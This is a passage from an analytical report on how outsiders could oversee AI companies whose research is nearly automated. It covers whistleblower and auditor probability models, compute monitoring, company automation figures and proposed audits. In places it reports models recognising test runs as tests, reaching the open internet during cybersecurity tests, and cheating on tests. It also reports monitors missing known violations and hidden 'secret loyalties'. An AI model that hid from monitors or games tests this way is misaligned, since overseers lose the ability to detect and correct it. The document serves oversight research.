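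In other cases, something has to carry information out of the company and influence back in. Today employees do much of this informally. Once few of them remain, law and contracts would have to do more of the job. GovAI warns that a lot of automation could take place without anyone outside seeing it, because existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI use in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report. It suggests that governments consider three measures:

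- requiring standard figures on automation from developers
- having independent bodies test AI systems before a company uses them internally
- stationing embedded auditors, outside examiners with standing access to staff and records, in some companies

Of these, figures are the easiest to arrange but also the easiest to manipulate. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders would struggle to verify numbers that companies collect about themselves, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They propose that outside organisations corroborate the numbers or collect them under contract. An embedded auditor could go further by comparing the figures with the logs and asking about any differences. The auditor would also know what the company is doing, and so would partly replace the human insiders whom automation removes.

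Access alone doesn't let outsiders change what a developer does. For that, they would need the power to attach conditions to further development, which GovAI also asks policymakers to consider, and they would have to use it before the agents had moved on to the next model. The optimists make a good case that oversight capacity could grow a great deal, but how much of it outsiders could use would depend on rules that mostly don't exist yet.

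### Computing power is easier to find and measure than expertise

The remaining argument relies on what outsiders can observe, rather than on the developer monitoring itself. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare computing power, data, algorithms and talent as inputs to AI. They rate computing power high on detectability, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. They also rate it high on quantifiability, because inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. They rate talent medium on detectability and low on quantifiability. A researcher's ability is hard to measure, and civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can track or direct people.

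Near-automation would move most research labour from people to data centres. The number of chips a developer has would then limit how many AI researchers it could run, whereas a satellite picture of an office reveals little about how good the human researchers inside are. A state could also stop the work, which it can't do when the work is human thinking. GovAI suggests that governments work with companies and data centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

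Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a state could use satellites to detect AI sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough power to run roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images spotted every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

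Outsiders can also use chip sales to track who owns AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and further work would probably reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. But they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if someone hid it deliberately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists further methods, including inspections, suppliers' records and checks that a data centre's design contains no hidden rooms. It predicts that inspectors would struggle with sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

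A large developer's main sites are rarely secret, though, and outsiders mostly want to know what goes on inside them. From above, a data centre where AI systems do research looks much like one where they answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, a state needs the operator's records or instruments on the premises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checks based on a site's total power use would fail if the building also housed non-AI work that used a lot of power, and that physical inspections may be much harder if the site is part of a military installation.

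Where metering works, it could make machine records more trustworthy. If the meters show the chips were busy for thirty days but the developer's logs cover only twenty, an auditor knows to ask about the other ten.

These advantages may fade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that computing power may not remain a useful point of control. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and automated research would presumably find them faster. Near-automation could therefore make oversight easier for a state at first but harder later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies own a growing share of AI supercomputers, which makes it harder for governments to track what AI can do. It suggests that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest systems and how much infrastructure they have in total.

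Metering also wouldn't end outsiders' dependence on people. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblowers as one way to find hidden sites, but note that small sites employ few people. Sastry and colleagues add that AI workers' talent can be a means of control, as when protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract. A meter or an off switch in a data centre gives the government power but doesn't give the staff any. GovAI warns that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

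## Simple models of leaks, review and AI auditors

Pessimists emphasize how many insiders automation would remove, and optimists reply that AI auditors could replace them. Simple arithmetic helps show how much the number of insiders or auditors matters. Most of the probabilities in it are guesses, so the results are better for comparing a large staff with a small one than for predicting what any company will do.

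### If insiders decide independently

Suppose n insiders know about something that outsiders ought to hear, and each of them independently reports it with probability q. The chance that a given insider stays quiet is 1 − q, so the chance that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance that at least one insider reports the problem is 99.3% with 500 insiders, 18.2% with 20 and 4.9% with 5. A company that went from 500 insiders to 5 would go from almost certain exposure to almost certain secrecy, even if nobody became less honest. To restore the 99.3% chance, each of the remaining five would need a 63% chance of reporting. n includes only people who know about the problem and understand it, so engineers who approve agents' work without reading it don't count.

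The weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently whether to report. If a company is equally likely to have a culture in which nobody reports anything or one in which each insider reports with probability 2%, the average probability is still 1%. But the chance of a report from 500 insiders falls to 50%, while for 5 insiders it barely changes, at 4.8%. Shared loyalties and restrictive contracts therefore remove much of the protection that a large staff gives. The simple formula overstates what outsiders would lose through automation, although a fall from 50% to 5% would still be large.

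Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, added time to this kind of model. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could keep a secret. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, his formula for the chance L of exposure within t years is:

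L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. This gave about 4 leaks per million people per year for PRISM, almost the same for Tuskegee, and about 245 for the FBI case.

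That sixty-fold range makes a great difference for a company the size of an AI developer. With 4,000 insiders, the chance of a leak within five years is 8% at the lowest rate and 96% at the highest. With 40 insiders, the chances are 0.08% and 5%. We can't tell from the model whether a large developer could keep a secret, but a small one probably could at either rate. Grimes thinks conspiracies that stay secret probably do so more because few people are involved than because their members are unusually discreet.

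Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make his leak rates too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who could have known, which would make the rates too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the figure of 30,000 for PRISM includes everyone at the agency. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators, but three cases with errors in opposite directions can't establish the true rate.

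Hagen reports another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, that the three whistleblowers were colleagues who came across the wrongdoing and had taken no part in it. The objection identifies a flaw in a model of conspirators, but it strengthens the pessimists' argument about AI companies, because automation would remove such bystanders too.

The mathematical mistake concerns groups whose size changes, which matters here because a developer's staff might shrink. In a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes's curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling as conspirators died, even though exposure can't be undone. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, and his results for groups of constant size did not change.

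Suppose a developer has 4,000 insiders in the first year and the number halves each year, leaving 250 in the fifth. At the highest leak rate, the corrected formula gives a 75% chance that a secret all insiders know from the start leaks within five years, whereas the original gives 26%. The true figure would be higher, because employees who leave can still talk. But if the secret begins in the fifth year, the chance that it leaks that year is about 6%. Former staff could tell outsiders a lot about how the company used to work but little about what it is doing now.

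The layoffs themselves might also make leaks more likely for a while. Grimes suggests that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest, and researchers watching their colleagues lose their jobs could react the same way.

Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Most large projects constantly need new members to do the work, but under near-automation a leader can expand a secret project with AI workers, without telling another person. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. If AI research moves very fast, even a leak that is certain to happen within two years could come too late.

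### If insiders wait for one another

More witnesses do not always make a report more likely. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which each member of a group would rather somebody else acted. If anyone acts, everyone gains b, and each person who acts loses a smaller amount, c. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b only if at least one of the other n − 1 players acts. The two are equal when the chance that all the others do nothing is c/b. From this it follows that the chance that somebody acts is:

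1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Each player's probability of acting falls as the group grows, because each relies more on the others. If the cost is half the benefit, the probability is 50% in a pair and 0.7% in a group of 100. The table compares the results with those for independent reporting.

| Number of insiders | Chance of a report if each reports independently with probability 1% | Chance of a report in the volunteer's dilemma, cost half the benefit |
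|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.1% |

If insiders behave as Diekmann's model predicts, a company that shrinks from 500 insiders to 5 becomes slightly more likely to have a whistleblower. In the model, the chance that anyone speaks up falls as a group grows, but most of that fall happens while the group is still very small.

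In experiments, large groups find a volunteer more often than the model predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once, for a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the group of about 100 with the lower cost, 21% volunteered, while the model predicts less than 1%. Groups of three had a volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The paper also describes an experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which people played repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were still more likely to have a volunteer.

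One explanation is that some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave all but one member of each group a 10-dollar bonus and asked who would give up part of it for the member who had received nothing. The share who volunteered at the first possible instant ranged from 15%, when helping cost 4 dollars and was anonymous, to 36%, when it cost 1 dollar and the group learned who had paid. Volunteering that early makes sense only for someone who prefers helping to letting others help. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, offers a different explanation, in which players dislike not knowing the odds of what others will do. Some members of a large group then always volunteer, and the chance that somebody acts rises to one.

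If a fixed share of insiders would report regardless of what others do, the chance that a company employs at least one such person follows the formula for independent reporting, with that share as q. The experiments therefore suggest that a larger staff makes a report more likely. But participants gave up only a few euros, and the share of insiders who would give up a career to report is surely far below 15%. For many insiders, what they would lose by reporting may outweigh any benefit they would feel, and in Diekmann's model such people never report.

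Independent reporting describes a company better when people work on separate projects and can't tell who else has noticed a problem. It also suits accidental leaks, and companies whose staff have an easy, anonymous way to reach a regulator. The volunteer's dilemma fits better when everyone knows about a problem, everyone knows that the others know, and the first person to speak will lose a job or valuable shares. Staff might wait for one another to report a flawed safety plan they have all discussed, but this probably wouldn't happen with a suspicious dataset that one engineer happens to open.

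The volunteer's dilemma seems to fit a nearly automated company, since its five senior people would know exactly who else could speak up. An executive could also work out much more easily which of them had talked. If shrinking from 500 insiders to 5 raised the harm a whistleblower expects to suffer from half the benefit of reporting to nine-tenths of it, the chance of a report would fall from 50% to 12%. The anonymity of a large staff may therefore matter more than any reluctance to go first.

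### Copies that miss the same problems

Similar arithmetic seems to favour AI auditors. Suppose each auditor misses 20% of problems. If three of them make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss a given problem is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and a few more auditors would bring it close to zero.

Engineers learned long ago not to trust this calculation for backup equipment. Three pumps that each fail rarely may all fail together if one flood reaches all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, and date its first guideline on modelling them to 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to causes that disable every component at once. Applied to k auditors that each miss a fraction m of problems, the chance that all of them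 miss a given problem is roughly:

βm + ((1 − β)m)^k

If half of each auditor's misses are shared, β is 0.5, and three auditors together miss 10.1% of problems instead of 0.8%. Adding copies reduces only the chance that all of them miss a problem independently, which is already about 0.1%, so the developer would still miss about 10% of problems with ten copies or a million. Reducing the overlap helps far more. If a tenth of the misses were shared, three auditors would miss 2.6%.

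The model is crude. According to PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models*, it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, ignoring cases where only some fail. That assumption is reasonable when every auditor is a copy of the same model and the shared cause is a flaw in that model's training. It is too pessimistic for auditors built by different companies, since one might catch a problem that two others miss.

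Still, different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models acting as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. An outside regulator that uses a rival company's model would therefore gain some independence, but less than it might expect.

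The size of the overlap is also hard to measure. If two auditors both approve a training run, their agreement doesn't show whether they are both right or have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that measuring shared error usually requires known correct answers, which are missing where oversight matters most. Examining the auditors' internal activity instead of their verdicts does not avoid the problem, because the paper found that errors in such readings are at least as correlated as errors in their verdicts. Outsiders could estimate β by planting known violations, but only for the kinds of violation they thought to plant.

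### How much of the work people could read

Human reviewers might catch what the AI auditors miss, if they saw enough of the work. A simple measure of review coverage is:

hours of human review available ÷ hours needed to read the output

Lermen estimates that agents write about ten thousand times as much as a thousand full-time reviewers can read, so the reviewers could read only about 0.01% of the output. Reading all of it would take roughly ten million reviewers. If the company kept only 40 reviewers, they could read about 0.0004%.

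Lermen assumes that one token is about one word, that other agents use the computing power whenever some are waiting for results, and that enough of it is left over for the agents' experiments. If too little is left, the agents will write less. But his projection of how fast the gap will widen counts only growth in hardware. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which could let a company run many more agents on the same chips.

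Reading hours are also a poor measure of oversight if most of the text is routine. The agents might write a trillion tokens in a day but make only thirty changes to the main training run, and a small team could examine all thirty properly. The share of important decisions that people check is a better measure than the share of text they read.

Even when coverage is tiny, a random sample can reveal a common problem. If one transcript in a thousand shows agents cheating on tests, reviewers who read 5,000 random transcripts have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one example. At 10,000 words each, a thousand people could read that many in less than a day. The chance depends on how many transcripts they read, so it would be the same if the agents produced a hundred times as many. Lermen's figures are therefore less alarming for behavior that recurs throughout the agents' work than for single events.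 If the evidence of a secret loyalty is in only one transcript, the chance of finding it by random reading equals the coverage, one in ten thousand.

This assumes that the reviewers choose their own sample, stay alert and can read what they find. Lermen warns that a developer might adopt models that reason in numbers instead of words because such models are more efficient. Reviewers would then have less to read and would understand less of what the agents were doing.

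### Replacing many people with many copies

Enough AI auditors could read everything, but adding copies doesn't remove a blind spot they all share. Suppose a developer has 500 insiders, each with a 1% chance of reporting a problem, and replaces them with five such insiders and ten thousand copies of an AI auditor that report straight to a regulator. Each copy misses 20% of problems, half of those because of the shared blind spot. Together the copies would report about 90% of problems, as many as about 230 insiders would. For ordinary errors, outsiders would lose little from the change and would probably hear about problems sooner.

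The copies don't help with the other 10% of problems. The chance that anyone reports one of these falls from 99.3% to 4.9%, and perhaps further, since insiders who trust the auditors have a new reason to leave reporting to someone else. An executive who wanted to hide a secret loyalty would try to put it where the auditors don't look, so these problems would not be a random selection.

Under these assumptions, another ten thousand copies would not raise the chance that a hidden problem is reported. Fifteen more insiders would raise it from 4.9% to 18.2%. Adding one auditor with different blind spots instead of the insiders would raise it to 52%, even if the auditor caught only half of what the copies missed.

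## Measurements from inside the AI companies

The calculations about leaks and auditors used mostly invented numbers. AI companies have started to publish real figures on how much of their research AI does, whom they hire, and how much of the agents' work people still check. Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves, using definitions they chose, and outsiders can so far verify very little.

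### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that this figure uses Epoch AI's scale. "Leads" is a 4 on that scale, where a person still supervises the work. Anthropic also rated more than 90% of its work at "AI collaborates" or higher, so about two-thirds of the work reached that level but not "leads". The company rated its own work, and the scale leaves a lot to judgement.

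In February the share was still below 1%, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German account of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. But the change behind that jump may have been more gradual. If most of a class misses the pass mark by one point, a little extra teaching can raise the pass rate from almost nothing to a majority. Similarly, many research tasks may have been just short of "leads" in February. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That may be right, but the last tasks to reach "leads" will probably be the hardest.

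OpenAI counts agents' working time instead. According to ai-monitor, each OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. This measures effort regardless of results, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment counts as much as one that spends them finding a better way to train a model. OpenAI also reports that agents complete almost half of several-hour research tasks without human help, which is a better indication of what that time achieves.

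Anthropic has published an almost identical figure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published about itself, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. But OpenAI's figure compares agents with researchers, while Anthropic's compares only interactive agents with all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. The similar figures therefore don't show that the two companies are equally automated.

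Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both this percentage and Anthropic's, which suggests much more automation, could be true of the same company. A person still supervises and corrects a task that AI "leads" in Anthropic's sense, so Google DeepMind would presumably count the resulting code in its 88%. The company's account has also shifted. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

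Bodkin and colleagues note that all three companies say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Code is easy to count, but a company that produces much more of it doesn't necessarily do much more research. Thomas Kwa has tried to infer from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers now work, though he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The discussion of his post includes an argument that limits such inferences. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each result needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. If a company's code output grows far more than that, its staff are probably using more code for each result, perhaps because trying out a mediocre idea now takes almost no effort.

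To check any of these figures, an outsider would need to re-rate a sample of the underlying tasks, logs or code changes without seeing the company's ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises something close to this. The company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and let them monitor metrics of this kind.

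### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to late October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

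METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how much of the work AI does. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that the rate for well-specified tasks was "around twice" the earlier one, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

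METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have sped up only slightly without it. This is the least certain part of the assessment, since METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The only cause it confidently rules out is faster growth in training compute. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at the company saw signs that it soon might.

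People who can test only released models would have had trouble seeing any of this. Mowshowitz points out that someone with data only on public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The data on unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Including other developers' models also lowers METR's estimate, to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

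Readers can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

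METR's position was also weaker than a regulator's would be. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That split is one of the three things the company now reports about itself, so outsiders have lost an early chance to see that kind of figure independently tested. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

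Even so, METR has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically. METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also expected Anthropic to change the public report.

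The second disagreement concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't rely on a threshold as a warning if it is vague enough for informed people to disagree about whether a company has crossed it, and the company itself decides. The same problem affects OpenAI, which defined its own "High" category for AI self-improvement and decides which models belong in it. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has placed there.

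### Whether people are leaving the process

Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring while agent hours were growing quickly. This is the best available evidence on the pessimists' prediction that developers will cut staff as AI takes over their work, but it doesn't show that total staff fell.

The junior share of a company's hires can fall even when the company hires more junior people. Suppose a company hires 200 technical staff one year, 80 of them junior, and 500 the next year, 100 of them junior. The junior share falls from 40% to 20%, but the company has hired more junior people and many more people overall, so its number of insiders would be growing. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative, and that individual employees' output rose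 as they adopted new AI tools. Such gains can either increase or reduce hiring.

Still, a company that recruits few beginners may run short of experienced engineers later, since people usually learn a system in detail by working on it. Anthropic's hiring managers also now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and the ability to implement things, which is sensible if agents do the implementing. But an engineer who was hired for her judgement and has never built a training pipeline would be less useful to a court or regulator that wanted to know how the company had built its model.

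A proper test of the premise would count researchers, engineers and safety staff separately at every large developer over several years. Total headcount would mislead, because a company can double its sales force while its research staff shrinks. Chan and colleagues think outside organisations could estimate the number of researchers from public sources, which makes it one of the few measurements that need no cooperation from the companies. Outsiders could detect a wave of departures from job profiles and staff lists, but not whether the remaining staff still knew what the agents were doing. A rich company is more likely to lose informed insiders in this second way than through departures.

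### How much people still read

Anthropic's employees already can't keep up with everything their AI agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading all of it would take even non-technical staff half of their working week. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring whole chains of agents, which the study calls "meta-work".

Researchers have described the same change in public. Bodkin and colleagues cite Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who is pseudonymous, recalled that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and put his company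 on its third step, where people manage by exception. The company is moving towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents. These are individuals' remarks, and enthusiasts for a tool may exaggerate how much they depend on it. But the remarks come from insiders and are unflattering to their employers, and without them outsiders would have little except averages to go on.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors signed on 29 November, gives figures on human review of AI agents' work at Anthropic. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's internal platform at the same time. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work as suspicious, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

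The account does not give the period these counts cover or explain how the fifty transcripts were chosen, and both matter. If staff picked them at random and 5% of the flagged transcripts showed serious misconduct, they would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one case. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would be 5%. If another AI system ranked the transcripts first and people read the fifty most alarming, they might miss little if the ranking was good. A monitor that flags anything slightly unusual will also produce a huge number of false alarms, and nobody needs to read all of those. The figures do establish that AI systems decide almost entirely which of the agents' actions a person ever sees.

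According to the same account, the institute has reason to doubt that they do this well. When its testers had GPT-6.2 Astra check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Yet machines can search more transcripts than any human team could read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company's search found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. But someone had to tell the system what to look for, and a company will tend to search for the problems it already suspects.

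Outsiders can measure human review in open-source projects, where the code and the comments on it are public. Bodkin and colleagues did this for leading AI projects up to June 2026. They found that the amount of code had grown, while human reviewers made fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. Anyone can repeat the analysis, which is not true of any company's figure. But it is an imperfect guide to review inside the companies that build frontier models, because a careful reviewer may read a change without commenting and these projects do not build such models.

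### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research. The table lists each metric, any direct bearing it has on oversight by outsiders, and a published example. A dash in the last column means that Bodkin and colleagues' survey of Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures includes nothing similar.

| Metric | Bearing on outside oversight | Published example |
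|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks | – | METR's tests of public models |
| 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | – | Related studies of productivity |
| 3. Share of planted sabotage that a company's oversight catches | Whether to trust internal checks | Outside attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | – | Developers' system cards |
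| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | – | Outside estimates |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | What insiders notice | Anthropic's survey, which METR criticised |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who really decides | – |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Whether staff still check the work | – |
| 9. Defects in AI output at each level of review | Whether review works | – |
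| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | What outsiders may need to act on | Individual incidents |
| 11. Number, seniority and performance of researchers | How many insiders there are | Mix of new hires in Wilmers and colleagues |
| 12. Division of computing power among activities | How far production relies on internal AI | Anthropic's own figures |
| 13. Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether capital is replacing staff | – |
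| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Which actions no person sees | – |

The first metric is the easiest to publish, because a tester needs only the model. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Tests for misaligned behaviour have a different weakness, which is that the model may recognise them. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of the institute's test runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

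Companies have published a good deal about what AI can do and how much they use it, but much less about who makes the important decisions and how often reviewers miss defects. That information would tell outsiders more about whether anyone is in control. Chan and colleagues recognise that some of it is commercially sensitive, and suggest that governments collect several of the metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These metrics include AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the number of subversion attempts. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide the developer outsiders most need to know about, one that had automated much more than the rest.

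The metrics are also more informative together than alone. Neither a rise in the number of decisions made with AI nor a small rise in defects is alarming by itself, but Chan and colleagues say that the two together could be a serious warning. However, no one has to respond to such a warning. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which any of its published figures would make it slow down, and that none of the figures shows whether staff understand what they are building.

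### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly with what they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose one piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They then question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

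The auditors would first spend months inside the company, with access to its code, plans and approval procedures. They would study the chosen work without telling the team, then call a meeting at notice too short for anyone to learn what they should already know. The session would last perhaps ninety minutes, and team members could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one member would have to show adequate understanding. The standard would be strictest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for the team's decisions. Nobody would have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole knows.

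If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work, including release for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw what it had already released. A team that avoided the meeting would face the same pause. Reports would go to the company's leaders and could also go to regulators, with an edited version for the public.

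A company could need only a small number of audits. The chance that random audits find at least one failure can be calculated with the formula for independent whistleblowers, using the failure rate instead of the chance that an insider reports. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they fail to understand a twentieth of it, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore suited to detecting the slow, general loss of understanding that employees already describe. It would probably miss one badly understood change among thousands of well-understood ones, unless something else drew the auditors' attention to it.

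An audit like this would also strengthen outside oversight, an effect its designers hardly discuss. A company could pass only by keeping people who knew what it was doing, and it would need more of them as its agents produced more work. Those people could later testify, resign or talk to a reporter. The drawback is that research could move no faster than people can follow it, so a company that adopted the audits without its rivals doing the same would risk falling behind. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors, but giving auditors the power to halt a release would be a much larger concession than letting them observe.

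The audits would also do little against deliberate wrongdoing, because they test whether people understand their work. An executive who had ordered a secret loyalty would understand it well, and he could send well-prepared colleagues to explain the rest of the training run. The auditors could not ask about the hidden part until they had found it themselves.

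## Experiments on human reviewers and AI auditors

Comprehension audits would work only if people who hand research to AI can still understand that research, and auditors would need other methods to find what someone has deliberately hidden. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both problems, and a few on whether AI workers would report misconduct. Most are small, and Anthropic's staff or research fellows ran many of them.

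### What people learn when AI does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make it harder to oversee. People who only watch a machine get little practice, yet must take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite her paper to argue for comprehension audits. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less and felt less ownership of the result.

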